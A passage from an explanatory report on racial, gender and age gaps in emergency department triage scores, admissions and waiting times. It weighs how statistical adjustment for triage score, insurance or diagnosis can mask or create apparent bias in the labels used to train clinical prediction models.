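Peitzman and colleagues also studied the 51,959 patients who were in the high-acuity area when their visit ended. Black patients had 1.47 times the odds of White patients of having started in a lower-acuity area, and Hispanic patients had 1.27 times the odds. The researchers conclude that nurses underestimated these patients' needs. This is stronger evidence of label bias than a gap in first placements, because it compares people who ended up with the same level of care. But staff decided which patients to move, and the count includes patients whom nurses placed correctly but who later got worse.

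At least one study found a difference in the opposite direction. Hoffmann and colleagues studied children with behavioral health symptoms and classified 58.1 percent of visits by Black children and 56.3 percent of visits by White children as overtriaged. Undertriage was almost equal, at 8.3 and 8.5 percent. The difference in overtriage is small and depends on a doubtful definition of the term, but the study gives no sign that nurses took Black children's crises less seriously. Triage of psychiatric complaints may differ from triage of pain, because a nurse who sees a patient as dangerous has a reason to score the patient as more urgent.

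### Men and women

The gender gap is also largest for pain. Peitzman and colleagues found that men's odds of being sent to the high-acuity area were 1.26 times women's overall, 1.55 times for chest pain, 1.58 times for any pain and 1.03 times for fever. If men who come in with chest pain are more often having heart attacks, some of this gap reflects medical need. It could equally come from nurses knowing the male pattern of heart attack better, and the records aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

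Vigil and colleagues found no difference between White men and White women at the VA. This evidence is weaker than the number of visits suggests, because only 9 percent of the patients were women and all of the patients had inflammatory or musculoskeletal conditions. Few would have come with chest pain that could signal a heart attack. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, which covers more than 30,000 visits in Jerusalem, reports no clinically important difference in how soon a nurse assessed each patient, but this is little evidence about the score the nurse then gave.

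Race and gender also combine differently from place to place. At the three southeastern hospitals, women who were Hispanic or not White were generally the least likely to get a high-acuity score. In the VA data, Black men had the least urgent scores. A developer who checks a model for gaps by race and by gender separately could miss both patterns.

### Admission

In the Boston records, the racial gap did not narrow at admission, although a physician makes that decision hours after triage and with test results in hand. Coggan and colleagues compared patients with the same triage score and found an odds ratio for admission of 0.74 for Black against White patients, so the gap in admissions adds to the gap in scores. For Hispanic patients, the admission gap was wider than the triage gap, with odds ratios of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively. Men had higher odds of admission than women in every racial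 group the researchers tested, with odds ratios from 1.13 among White patients to 1.24 among Asian patients. They found the reverse for only one complaint, self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

How visits were classified may have added to the gap. The "not admitted" group includes 12,934 visits in which the patient left before the visit was over and 6,436 that ended in transfer, often because the patient needed a bed elsewhere. Counting early departures as "not admitted" lowers the recorded admission rate of any group that leaves early more often, but this can't be the main explanation. Even if all 12,934 of those visits had been by Black patients, excluding them would raise the raw odds ratio only from 0.52 to about 0.65.

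The missing insurance data are harder to dismiss. Physicians sometimes admit people for reasons other than illness, such as having nobody at home or no regular doctor to see them the next day. Insurance, marital status and language would partly indicate these circumstances. There is some evidence that they do not fully explain the gaps. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) had insurance data for every visit to a children's hospital in Boston and still found an odds ratio of 0.77 for Black against White children, though it found no significant difference between girls and boys.

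As with triage scores, the gap in admissions doesn't show which group staff misjudged. Physicians may have sent home Black patients who should have stayed, or admitted White patients who could safely have gone home.

### Why length of stay is the hardest label to read

Triage scores have a direction, since level 2 is more urgent than level 3, but a longer stay is not in general better or worse than a shorter one. A patient who stayed five hours instead of three may have spent the extra two having a scan that found a blood clot, or waiting on a trolley in a corridor. A short stay may mean that treatment was fast, or that the physician stopped looking too soon.

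Differences can also cancel out. If patients in one group waited 40 minutes longer for a physician and then got 40 minutes less testing, the records would show no gap in length of stay, even though the group fared worse in both respects.

In the Boston adult records, Black patients were more likely than matched White patients to have a long stay before admission (odds ratio 1.14) but not before discharge (0.99). If half of the White patients had a long stay before admission, a ratio of 1.14 means that about 53 percent of the Black patients did. The ratios were similar, at 1.11 and 1.01, when Coggan and colleagues counted only the longest quarter of stays as long. Black patients with psychiatric complaints, however, were less likely than White patients to have a long stay.

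At the children's hospital, Black children stayed 40 minutes longer than matched White children before admission and 9 minutes less before discharge. Hispanic children stayed 26 minutes longer before admission and 8 minutes less before discharge. A model trained on total length of stay, without separating admissions from discharges, would combine delays with shorter stays that might reflect either efficiency or hurried examinations.

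Researchers have to time the parts of a visit separately to see how long each one takes. Carreras Tartak and colleagues timed the parts up to the physician's decision. Coggan and colleagues, at the children's hospital, also timed the wait after that decision. In *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors*, Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues (2025) measured the same wait, known as boarding, for 22,291 adult admissions to general medical wards at a hospital that assigns beds largely by a fixed procedure.

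| Part of the visit | Patients | Black patients' time compared with White patients' (95 percent interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to physician | All adults | 3 minutes longer (2 to 4) | Carreras Tartak and colleagues |
| Physician to decision | Admitted adults | 21 minutes longer (16 to 26) | Carreras Tartak and colleagues |
| Physician to decision | Discharged adults | 1 minute longer (3 shorter to 4 longer) | Carreras Tartak and colleagues |
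| Decision to departure | Admitted children | 20 minutes longer (7 to 33) | Coggan and colleagues |
| Bed request to departure | Admitted adults | 14 minutes longer (22 shorter to 51 longer) | Prucnal and colleagues |

The adult figures in the first three rows come from the hospital that produced the Boston records, and they show the same split between admitted and discharged patients. Much of the adults' delay came before the decision to admit, so waiting for a bed probably doesn't explain all of it. For the children, about half of the 40 minutes came after that decision. Prucnal and colleagues found no significant difference by race, possibly because beds were assigned by a fixed procedure. But their interval is wide enough to include the 20 minutes from the children's hospital, so the two results don't conflict.

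Prucnal and colleagues did find that patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, waited 85 minutes longer for a bed than patients with commercial insurance. Sicker patients can also wait longer. Patients with a triage score of 2 waited about two hours longer than those with a 3, where 2 is the more urgent score, and patients who needed isolation for an infection waited almost two hours longer than those who did not. A long stay can therefore result from greater need even when all of the extra time is spent waiting.

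The average wait for a bed at that hospital was 21 hours, and 35 percent of patients waited more than a day. In their study of Boston adults, Coggan and colleagues excluded stays of more than 24 hours as possible recording errors. That was reasonable for records from before 2020, but a developer who applied the same rule to newer records from a crowded hospital could remove the longest delays.

Comparing only admitted patients can mislead, because the admission decision itself shows a racial gap. If physicians send home some borderline Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been White, the Black patients who are admitted will be sicker on average, or harder to diagnose, and may need longer stays. The 21 extra minutes before the decision could be a delay in treating Black patients, a higher threshold for admitting them, or more complicated illness. Carreras Tartak and colleagues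 adjusted only for age, sex and triage score, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For women and girls, thoroughness is a more plausible explanation than neglect. Girls stayed 26 minutes longer than boys before admission and 10 minutes longer before discharge, and staff ordered more laboratory tests for them. Coggan and colleagues suggest that the hospital may have overtested girls. If so, their longer stays reflect more care than they needed.

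### Patients passed over in the queue

Length of stay includes the wait for a treatment space, which depends on whom staff call next. The usual rule is to call the patient with the most urgent score, or the one who arrived first if scores are equal. In *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023) checked how often two Connecticut emergency departments broke this rule by reconstructing who was waiting each time a space opened. For example, a level 3 patient who had been waiting since eleven was passed over if staff took another level 3 patient who had arrived at noon.

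Staff passed the patient over at least once in 28.8 percent of 314,763 visits. The differences by race were small. After adjustment for triage score, insurance, language and department conditions, Black and Hispanic patients were each passed over 1.05 times as often as White patients. Medicaid patients were passed over 1.11 times as often as privately insured patients. The odds of going in ahead of another patient were also lower for these groups, with odds ratios of 0.94 for Black patients, 0.87 for Hispanic patients and 0.81 for Medicaid patients. There were no significant differences among the 10,634 sickest arrivals, whose care mostly follows protocols.

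Some of these jumps were medically justified, since a patient's condition may have worsened in the waiting room without the records showing it. In *Disparities in emergency department prioritization and rooming of patients*, Lin, Argon and colleagues (2022) compared more similar patients by looking only at level 3 patients at one academic hospital. They matched each of 1,612 patients who went in early with the people that patient had overtaken. Black patients' odds of going in early were 0.64 times those of White patients. The unadjusted rates were 9.1 percent for Black patients and 11.5 percent for White patients. Sex and Hispanic ethnicity made no significant difference.

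Queue jumping distorts recorded waiting times in three ways. First, a patient's wait comes to depend on staff decisions about other patients, so two patients with otherwise identical records can have very different waits. Second, a biased triage score hides some of the unfairness. If a nurse gives a 3 to a patient who should have had a 2, every level 2 patient who arrives later goes ahead, and this isn't counted as a jump because it follows the rule. Sangal and colleagues note that their figures may be too low for this reason. Third, patients who had been passed over were slightly more likely to leave before their care was complete (odds ratios of 1.02 to 1.03). Studies of length of stay usually exclude these visits, and so lose some of the longest waits. Queue jumping can't be measured in the Boston records because their dates have been shifted.

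A shorter wait isn't always an advantage either. At the hospital in St. Paul, Black patients waited 3.5 minutes less than matched White patients, and 18 minutes less if they had chest pain. This is probably because nurses sent a larger share of Black patients to a fast-track area (22.6 against 18.5 percent), where spaces opened sooner and a physician assistant or nurse practitioner usually provided the care instead of a physician. A model trained to predict waiting times there would learn that Black patients are seen quickly, but it couldn't learn which type of clinician saw them.

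### Age

The widest gaps in the Boston records are between age groups. Compared with patients under 30, those in their eighties had 2.15 times the odds of a high-acuity score and 4.27 times the odds of admission. Most of this difference probably reflects greater need, since the oldest patients are far more likely to die or enter intensive care. Equal scores at every age could therefore mean that triage was underestimating how sick older patients were.

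The matching was also too coarse to make old and young patients comparable. For the triage score, it used no medical history apart from recent visits, so an 85-year-old and a 25-year-old with abdominal pain and normal vital signs could form a pair. For admission, the researchers grouped the Charlson score into 0, 1, and 2 or more, which puts a patient with several serious illnesses in the same band as a patient with two. Older patients are more likely to have several. Any differences that remained after matching would appear as an effect of age.

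To provide evidence against this explanation, a study would have to compare patients of different ages but equal need, using a measure that does not come from the nurse, such as injury severity. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* uses a severity score based on the injuries themselves and reports that nurses at a hospital in Kraków, Poland, undertriaged 34.4 percent of severely injured patients aged 65 and over. Many of the undertriaged patients with head and neck injuries were fully conscious, which may have hidden how badly hurt they were. The study has no younger group for comparison. A much lower rate among younger people with equally severe injuries would be good evidence of label bias against older patients, even though older patients get more urgent scores overall.

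Nguyen found that the ESI predicts death or early intensive care less well in patients aged 80 and over (AUC 0.754) than in those aged 18 to 64 (AUC 0.818). A model trained on the scores would therefore learn from a less informative label for the oldest patients, who are at greatest risk, whether or not the label is biased.

Waiting times add a second reason for doubt. Malmer, Fällman and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment*, examined 1.74 million visits to seven emergency departments in Stockholm, which use a Swedish triage scale. Patients aged 80 and over waited 12 percent less than those under 40 because their triage scores were more urgent, but 7 percent longer after adjustment for triage priority and complaint. The risk of a bad outcome rises with age even within a triage level, so one would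 expect older patients to be seen sooner than younger ones with the same priority. Lin and colleagues did find this among level 3 patients in the United States, where 12.6 percent of those over 70 went in early, compared with 9.4 percent of those aged 18 to 40.

An experiment could give nurses the same written case with only the patient's age changed. If only race were changed, a difference in scores would be hard to defend. A difference by age would be much weaker evidence of bias, because an 85-year-old may be in more danger than a 25-year-old with the same symptoms. Checking whether the difference in scores matches the difference in danger again requires outcomes from real patients.

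## What adjusting for complaint and diagnosis does to the gap

The adjusted odds ratios for the Boston records would have been different if the researchers had matched patients on other variables. Adjustment can remove a difference unrelated to how staff treated patients, but it can also hide the unequal treatment the researchers are looking for, or create a gap where none existed. The effect depends on what determined each control variable's value, and when.

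### Common causes, mediators and common effects

A common cause affects both who is in each group and the outcome. Suppose the share of Black patients at a hospital rose over ten years, while physicians admitted a smaller share of patients of every race because beds were short. The combined records would show a lower admission rate for Black patients even if physicians ignored race. Adjusting for the year of the visit would correctly remove this gap.

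Few variables in an emergency record work this way when the groups are racial. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes an argument by Kaufman and Cooper that race comes before everything else researchers measure about a person's social position, body and mind. Age is the main exception because it often differs between racial groups and affects need, and hospital staff don't decide it.

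Most of the other variables are at least partly mediators. If Black patients more often have public insurance, and physicians admit publicly insured patients less readily, then insurance accounts for part of the racial gap in admission. Adjusting for insurance removes that part from the estimate, even though it reflects real differences in who was admitted.

A common effect is a variable that two others both influence. Among patients who share its value, those two become linked even if they were unrelated before. The triage score is a common effect of group and need wherever nurses score the groups differently. If nurses tend to score Black patients as less urgent than they are, a Black patient with a score of 2 is probably sicker than a White patient with the same score.

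Records contain no direct measure of a patient's need for care, so researchers adjust for variables related to it, such as complaint and diagnosis. The later a variable is recorded, the more staff decisions have influenced it.

| Control | Who sets it, and when | Role when comparing admissions by race |
|---|---|---|
| Year of visit | The calendar | Common cause |
| Age | Birth date | Close to a common cause |
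| Insurance, neighborhood | Circumstances before arrival | Mostly a mediator |
| Chief complaint | Patient describes it and nurse writes it, on arrival | Evidence of need; also a mediator if staff write down the same symptoms differently |
| First vital signs | Devices, at triage | Mostly evidence of need |
| Triage score | Nurse, minutes after arrival | Evidence of need, mediator and common effect |
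| Tests | Physician, during the stay | Evidence of need, mediator and common effect |
| Final diagnosis | Physicians and coders, after the tests | The same, and sometimes a result of the admission itself |

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, rules some of these out by requiring that the decision under study not affect the controls. This holds if researchers measure the controls at or before the time of the decision. Peitzman and colleagues did not meet this requirement, because they adjusted a patient's first placement for the outcome of the visit. They used the outcome to measure how ill the patient was, but where staff first place a patient can influence what they find and do afterwards.

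### The children's hospital in Boston

Coggan and colleagues' study of the children's hospital best shows the effect of adding controls. They analyzed 339,400 visits by 179,944 patients between 2019 and 2024. Physicians admitted 12.5 percent of visits by Black children and 25.5 percent of visits by White children. The researchers calculated the odds ratio three times, first pairing visits at random, then pairing them on a list of variables, and then on a longer list.

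| Pairs made alike on | Visits by Black children in the comparison | Black against White | Hispanic against White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,853 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| The child's background: age, sex, language, insurance, neighborhood deprivation, distance from the hospital, state, weight, earlier visits and earlier diagnoses | 26,461 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Background and the visit: complaint, triage score, vital signs throughout the stay, current diagnoses, time and mode of arrival, crowding | 24,867 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

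The researchers had about 300 variables available. For each comparison, they used a form of regression that keeps only the variables most useful for predicting a child's group. They then checked that the matched groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every variable. For Asian children, the ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.95 and was no longer statistically significant.

Adjusting for the full list of controls removed about two-thirds of the gap between Black and White children on a logarithmic scale, which treats 0.5 and 2 as equally far from 1. This doesn't show that background and illness explain two-thirds of the gap and bias explains the rest, a kind of reading Jackson warns against. A gap can shrink after adjustment because of how researchers selected or measured the patients, so the reduction doesn't establish what caused the gap or what a hospital should change to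 close it.

The change from 0.44 to 0.56 in this study is hard to interpret because the two ratios describe different children. About half of the Black children's visits were dropped because no White child's visit was similar enough. The gap varied widely between groups of children, so losing these visits could change the average even if the added controls explained nothing. Coggan and colleagues found no significant racial gap among privately insured children or in the most deprived quarter of neighborhoods. Black children who lived near the hospital were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, while those who lived far away were less likely.

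Another problem with the change from 0.56 to 0.77 is that the added controls include the triage score. Among otherwise similar children, Black children had 0.70 times the odds of White children of getting a level 2 score. Physicians went on to admit 41 percent of the children at level 2, 15 percent at level 3 and under 1 percent at level 4. The last step compares Black and White children who got the same score from nurses, so it leaves out any effect of the scoring itself. It also adds the complaint, the vital signs and the diagnoses at once, so we can't tell from the published ratios which of them changed the result.

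A sizeable gap in admissions remained among children who looked alike on everything the hospital had recorded, and loosening the matching rule barely changed it, from 0.77 to 0.76. The recorded differences used in the matching therefore do not fully account for the gap. As a measure of bias, 0.77 could be too close to 1 or too far from it, depending on two errors that work in opposite directions.

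### How adjusting for the triage score can hide a gap

In the earlier example, groups W and B each have 1,000 patients, and 300 in each group need urgent care, but nurses score group B lower. The recorded high-acuity rates are 34.5 percent for W and 28.0 percent for B. Suppose physicians rely entirely on the score, admitting 55 percent of patients with a high-acuity score and 25 percent of the others, whatever their group.

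| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-acuity scores | 345 | 280 |
| Admitted from these (55%) | 190 | 154 |
| Other scores | 655 | 720 |
| Admitted from these (25%) | 164 | 180 |
| All admissions | 354 (35.4%) | 334 (33.4%) |
| Truly urgent among high-acuity scores | 70% | 75% |
| Truly urgent among other scores | 9% | 12.5% |

Physicians admit fewer patients from group B than from group W, with an odds ratio of 0.92, although the groups are equally ill. Among patients with the same triage score, physicians admit both groups at the same rate, 55 percent at one score and 25 percent at the other. A researcher who adjusts for the score therefore gets an odds ratio of exactly 1 and may report that the hospital admits the two groups alike. But of the 300 patients in each group who need urgent care, physicians admit 147 in group W and 138 in group B.

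Adjusting for the triage score cannot settle even the narrower question of whether physicians added to any unfairness by nurses, because patients with the same score are not equally ill. In this example, physicians admitted both groups at the same rate at each score. But Group B is sicker at both levels of the score, because some of its patients needed a higher score than they received. Physicians who looked past the score would admit more of Group B.

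Suppose instead that physicians judge need independently of the score, and admit 60 percent of patients who need urgent care and 20 percent of the rest. They then admit 320 patients from each group, which fully corrects the nurses' error. After adjustment for the score, however, they appear to favor group B. Among patients with high-acuity scores, they admit 50.0 percent of group B and 47.8 percent of the other group. Among the remaining patients, they admit 25.0 and 23.7 percent. If physicians were also biased against group B, their bias could cancel out this difference and produce an adjusted odds ratio of 1.

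Both Boston studies adjusted admissions for the triage score. At the children's hospital, among children with a triage score of 2, the odds of admission for Black children were 0.86 times those for White children. If nurses undertriaged the Black children, those who scored 2 were probably sicker than the White children who did, and 0.86 understates the physicians' contribution to the gap.

### Severity that never reached the record

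That reasoning assumes that the triage gap comes from label bias. In the lower-need version of the example, nurses score both groups by the same standard, and fewer of group B's high-acuity patients truly need urgent care. If physicians again admit 60 percent of urgent patients and 20 percent of the rest, they admit 42.9 percent of group B's high-acuity patients and 47.8 percent of group W's, an odds ratio of 0.82. This adjusted gap is wider than the 0.86 at the children's hospital, even though nobody in the invented hospital has treated anyone unfairly. The gap arises because the score captures only part of patients' need, and physicians can see more of that need than researchers can.

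The same 0.86 can therefore understate or overstate bias at admission, depending on whether the triage scores were biased. The records of scores and admissions are not enough to determine whether they were.

*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes the same pair of errors for income and education. Adjusting for social position hides the effects that race has through it. Any part of social position that researchers don't measure makes the remaining effect of race look too large. The errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

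The adult Boston comparison misses much of the difference in severity between patients because its measures are coarse. Coggan and colleagues put heart rates from 100 to 150 beats a minute in a single band, so the invented patient with a rate of 104 could be paired with someone whose rate was 148. They sorted free-text complaints into 54 common kinds, and 12 percent of visits fitted none of them. Even a correctly sorted complaint covers a wide range of illness, since "abdominal pain" can mean constipation or appendicitis. At the children's hospital, the odds ratio for Black against White children was 0.48 among those with abdominal pain and 0.46 among those who were vomiting, well below the overall 0.77. These lower ratios could mean that staff doubt Black families most when the evidence is a child's account of pain, or that the White children with these complaints more often had something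 serious.

A broader pattern in the children's data can be read in the same two ways. The racial gap in admissions shrank as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation became more abnormal for the child's age. Coggan and colleagues take this as a sign that bias operates where clinicians have the most discretion, which is plausible and agrees with the findings on triage. But a child with normal vital signs can still be very ill, and the researchers' data often lacked other signs of illness, such as a tender abdomen or unusual sleepiness. Unrecorded severity therefore also matters most when vital signs are normal.

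Unrecorded severity could explain the gap only if White children were sicker than Black children with similar records. This is possible because the hospital is a specialist center. A quarter of visits came from more than 21 miles away, and some families may have driven past nearer hospitals because their child had a complicated condition. If this was more often true of White families, it would help explain why the gap depended on distance and reversed for children living nearby. The researchers adjusted for earlier diagnoses and transfers from other hospitals, so the explanation requires differences in severity that those adjustments missed. They had no data on the medicines children were already taking, which might have captured some of those differences.

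### Why the diagnosis is the riskiest control

Adjusting for the diagnosis may not fully account for unrecorded severity, even though a diagnosis identifies the illness that the complaint only hints at. An illness that nobody tests for may never enter the record, so patients whom physicians investigate less will tend to leave with vaguer and milder codes.

Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 patients who arrive short of breath, 100 of them because of a blood clot in the lung. Physicians order the scan that finds the clot for 80 of those 100 patients in group W and 60 in group B. They admit 90 percent of the patients whose scan shows a clot. Everyone else gets the code "shortness of breath", and physicians admit 20 percent of them.

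Of the patients who have a clot, physicians admit 76 in group W and 62 in group B. A researcher who adjusts for diagnosis will not find this gap, because both groups have a 90 percent admission rate among patients coded with a clot and a 20 percent rate among those coded with shortness of breath. The 40 patients in group B whose clots physicians missed were coded with shortness of breath, so the researcher has compared them with people who were only breathless. Adjusting for the chief complaint, which was recorded before anyone ordered a scan, would have shown more of the difference.

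The evidence that physicians investigate some groups less is mixed. Coggan and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black adults received less thorough investigations. At the children's hospital, they found that Hispanic children were less likely than White children to have imaging, and that Black and Hispanic children were less likely to get intravenous drugs. They found no significant difference in how often physicians ordered laboratory tests. These comparisons adjusted for the current diagnosis, so they may understate the differences between groups, because if a scan produces a diagnosis, children with that diagnosis will tend to have had the same scan.

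The admission decision can also affect which diagnoses a child receives, which would violate Jackson's condition that the decision under study must not affect the controls. The study counted a diagnosis as current if staff noted it within a day of the visit. A child admitted at noon can have more tests on the ward that afternoon and get a code that an equally ill child sent home never gets. The vital signs raise a similar concern because the study used the highest, lowest and average readings from the whole stay. A child who waits longer for a bed has more readings, and so more chances of an extreme one.

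Earlier diagnoses are safer to adjust for because they come before the visit, but they still depend on access to care. A child with asthma who rarely sees a doctor may never have been diagnosed, and in the records that child resembles a healthy one. If Black children more often go undiagnosed, the adjusted comparison pairs them with White children who are less ill.

The adult study largely avoided this danger because it hardly adjusted for diagnosis. Coggan and colleagues say they accounted for the final diagnosis of each stay, but they used the Charlson score, which covers illnesses such as heart failure, diabetes and cancer. An otherwise healthy patient who needs surgery for appendicitis scores 0, the same as one with a sprained ankle. The study therefore can't support its statement that Black patients had worse outcomes even when their stays ended in similar diagnoses. Its odds ratio of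 0.74 for admission is less likely than the children's 0.77 to hide bias that affects the diagnosis, but more likely to include real differences in illness.

### Adjusting an analysis is not the same as training a model

Adjusting for complaint and diagnosis means comparing patients who are similar in both. A model given the same variables as inputs can use them in its predictions, but neither step corrects the labels it is trained on.

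In the example where physicians relied entirely on the score, a model given the triage score would predict a 55 percent chance of admission for patients scored as high-acuity and 25 percent for the others. Those predictions would match the recorded admissions in both groups, so an audit that adjusted for the score would find nothing wrong. But among patients who need urgent care, the average prediction would be 49 percent in group W and 46 percent in group B. The model would reproduce the nurses' bias without any information about group, because the score already contains that bias.

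Matching also discards visits that a developer would normally train on. The children's ratio of 0.77 covers fewer than half of the Black children's visits, chosen because they resembled visits by White children. Across all visits, the ratio was 0.44. Part of that larger gap reflects need, which a good model should learn, so 0.44 doesn't measure the harm either. The relevant gap for a given tool is the one among patients whose inputs to that tool are similar. A triage tool runs minutes after arrival, before there is a diagnosis, so its predictions could still show a gap even if a study found none after adjusting for diagnosis.

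### Which differences count as unfair

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would disagree about what to adjust for, because they disagree about which causes of a gap are acceptable. The most widely used starting point is the Institute of Medicine's report *Unequal Treatment* (2003), which defines three terms. A difference is any gap in the quality of care. A disparity is the part of a difference that does not come from access to care, clinical need, the patient's preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Discrimination is the part of a disparity that comes from bias, stereotyping or uncertainty in the clinical encounter.

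This definition of discrimination is wide because it includes uncertainty. A physician who has trouble understanding a patient's account will rely more on expectations about patients of that kind, and may then match treatment to need less well, even without any hostility. The committee also accepted a patient's preference, such as refusing admission, as a reason for a gap only if the patient fully understood the options.

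Researchers disagree about whether the definition calls for adjusting for insurance. It excludes differences due to access, and the committee gave insurance coverage as an example of access, which suggests adjusting for it. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, follows researchers who adjust for health but deliberately leave in differences that arise through income, education and insurance. They reason that if poorer patients get worse care for the same illness, and Black patients are more often poor, the result is a racial disparity. Choi acknowledges that this is only one way to apply the definition.

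Leaving insurance out of the list is not enough to achieve this, because insurance and health are related, so matching patients on health also shifts the mix of insurance. Choi's method first weights patients to balance every variable and then undoes the part of the weighting that balanced the social ones. Let *e*(all) be the probability that a patient is Black given all the variables, and *e*(social) the probability given only the social ones. The weights are

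*e*(social) / *e*(all) for Black patients, and (1 − *e*(social)) / (1 − *e*(all)) for White patients.

If a patient has a 40 percent chance of being Black based on income and insurance, and adding health status lowers it to 20 percent, a Black patient with that profile counts as 2 people and a White patient with the same profile counts as 0.75. This weighting makes the two groups alike in health at each level of social position but leaves each group's mix of incomes and insurance unchanged. Choi applied the method to 5,380 intensive care patients, among whom Black patients were 1.86 percentage points less likely than White patients to have a catheter placed in the heart. The method adjusts for blood pressure, which tended to be lower in White patients, because low blood pressure is a medical reason for the procedure. It does not adjust for education.

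Jackson calls a variable "allowable" if differences that run through it are fair. For decisions about diagnosis, the allowable variables are usually the patient's symptoms and test results, and for treatment they also include other illnesses. Social position is normally not allowable. The choice also depends on the purpose. Black patients more often arrive with chronic illnesses because of barriers to earlier care, and a researcher studying how patients fare afterwards might refuse to adjust for those illnesses because medicine could respond to them better. A regulator ranking clinics might adjust for them, because otherwise clinics would have a reason to avoid complicated patients. Other researchers choose different variables. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) treats only age and sex as allowable in its application.

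Emergency records complicate this scheme, because a variable that is allowable in principle can still come from an unfair decision. Severity of illness would be a fair reason to admit one person and not another, but the triage score is a nurse's opinion of how ill the patient is. Adjusting for the score means accepting that opinion.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo make this objection about police data in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020). Researchers often study whether officers use more force against Black civilians by comparing people whom the police have stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the White people in the records will tend to pose a greater threat, and equal use of force against the two groups will conceal bias. Knox and colleagues show that adding control variables often cannot fix the estimate under those conditions, even if it covers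 only people who were stopped. Comparing patients with the same triage score has the same structure, because the score also records a decision that may be biased.

Police records omit people whom officers saw but did not stop, whereas emergency department records include patients at every triage level and those whom physicians sent home. A researcher who distrusts the triage score can therefore drop it from the controls and measure the whole gap, though not for people who never came to the hospital.

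Some statisticians object that race has no causal "effect", because nobody can change a person's race and observe what happens. In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a way to interpret the figure for race in an adjusted regression that avoids this objection. If the regression controls for social and economic circumstances, and researchers have dealt with other confounding, the figure is the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same circumstances. Knox and colleagues avoid the objection differently, by imagining a person of another race in the civilian's place in the same police encounter.

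Imagining another patient in the same bed tests whether staff would have acted differently. Insurance then counts as part of the circumstances only if staff respond to it separately from race. Equalizing social circumstances instead estimates how much of the gap would remain in a fairer society, which is more useful to a government than to someone choosing training data.

For training data, the definition of label bias settles part of the dispute, because it compares patients with equal need, whatever causes their labels to differ. If nurses give publicly insured children less urgent scores than their condition warrants, and more Black children have public insurance, the labels are biased by race, and adjusting for insurance would hide that bias. Coggan and colleagues adjusted triage scores for insurance and neighborhood, which they assumed nurses knew or could guess, to separate the effect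 of race from that of social class. That is a reasonable aim, but their 0.70 leaves out any bias that works through class. For admissions, the ratio closest to what a developer needs would adjust for age, complaint and the first vital signs, but not for insurance, the triage score or the diagnosis. None of the three ratios they report does this.

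## Checking triage scores against what patients turned out to need

Researchers can't tell from a gap in triage scores which group nurses misjudged, no matter how carefully they adjust it. To find out, they need a standard, meaning some measure other than the triage nurse's judgment of how urgently each patient needed care. They can then count the nurses' errors and compare them across groups. Given the definition of label bias, the most relevant figure is the share of patients in each group who got a high-acuity score, among those who needed urgent care by the standard.

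Good standards are hard to find, because most of what the record contains after triage is the work of other clinicians.

### Later treatment as the standard

The largest study of this kind, by Sax and colleagues, uses the 5.3 million California visits. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments into four grades of urgency. Grade 1 covers death in the department and life-saving measures within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator or moving them to intensive care. Grade 2 includes the same measures after the first hour and a list of critical drugs. The researchers then compared each patient's ESI level with the most urgent treatment they received and the number of types of resource they used.

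| Nurse's score | Undertriage if the patient... | Overtriage if the patient... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | used fewer than two types of resource and had no grade 1 or 2 treatment |
| 2 | had a grade 1 treatment | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | had a grade 1 or 2 treatment | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | used two or more types of resource, had any graded treatment, or was admitted | used no resources |
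| 5 | used any resource, had any graded treatment, or was admitted | (not possible) |

By these definitions, nurses mistriaged 32.2 percent of visits, overtriaging 28.9 percent and undertriaging 3.3 percent. Of the patients who later had a grade 1 or 2 treatment, 65.9 percent had a high-acuity score. The rest included level 3 patients with septic shock and level 4 patients having a stroke. Sax and colleagues think that about two-thirds of the undertriaged visits may have been less clinically important, such as those where a level 4 patient needed one more type of test than the nurse expected.

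Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6 percent higher relative risk of overtriage. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, neighborhood, earlier illnesses, vital signs and hospital, among other things, but not for chief complaint. Hispanic and Asian patients' risks were within 2 percent of White patients'. Black patients' extra risk of undertriage is small in absolute terms. With overtriaged visits excluded, as in the researchers' analysis, nurses undertriaged 4.2 percent of White patients' visits, and an 18.5 percent increase would bring that to 5.0 percent.

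Nurses both undertriaged and overtriaged Black patients more often than White patients. Simply scoring Black patients lower for the same need would have made overtriage less common, so it can't explain both errors. One explanation is that nurses judged Black patients less accurately, perhaps because they got less information from them. Another is that the standard itself misclassifies some visits. Its grade 2 treatments include injected psychotropic drugs, which staff use to calm agitated patients, so a level 3 patient whom staff later sedate counts as undertriaged. If staff sedate Black men more readily than other patients who are equally agitated, the extra sedations would count as triage errors by the nurse. This could help explain why Black men had a 41 percent higher relative risk of undertriage than White women.

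Sedation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 24,181 of the undertriaged level 3 visits, staff gave one of the critical drugs in grade 2, and in half of those the drug was concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution used mainly for low blood sugar. A nurse who assigns level 3 to a patient with dangerously low blood sugar has probably missed something.

### Lower risks for women and older patients

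In the California results, women had 0.81 times men's risk of undertriage. This doesn't fit the idea that nurses take women's symptoms less seriously than men's, which is one possible explanation for the gender gap in the Boston scores. Patients aged 80 and over had 0.66 times the risk of undertriage of patients under 30. Women and older patients also had lower risks of overtriage.

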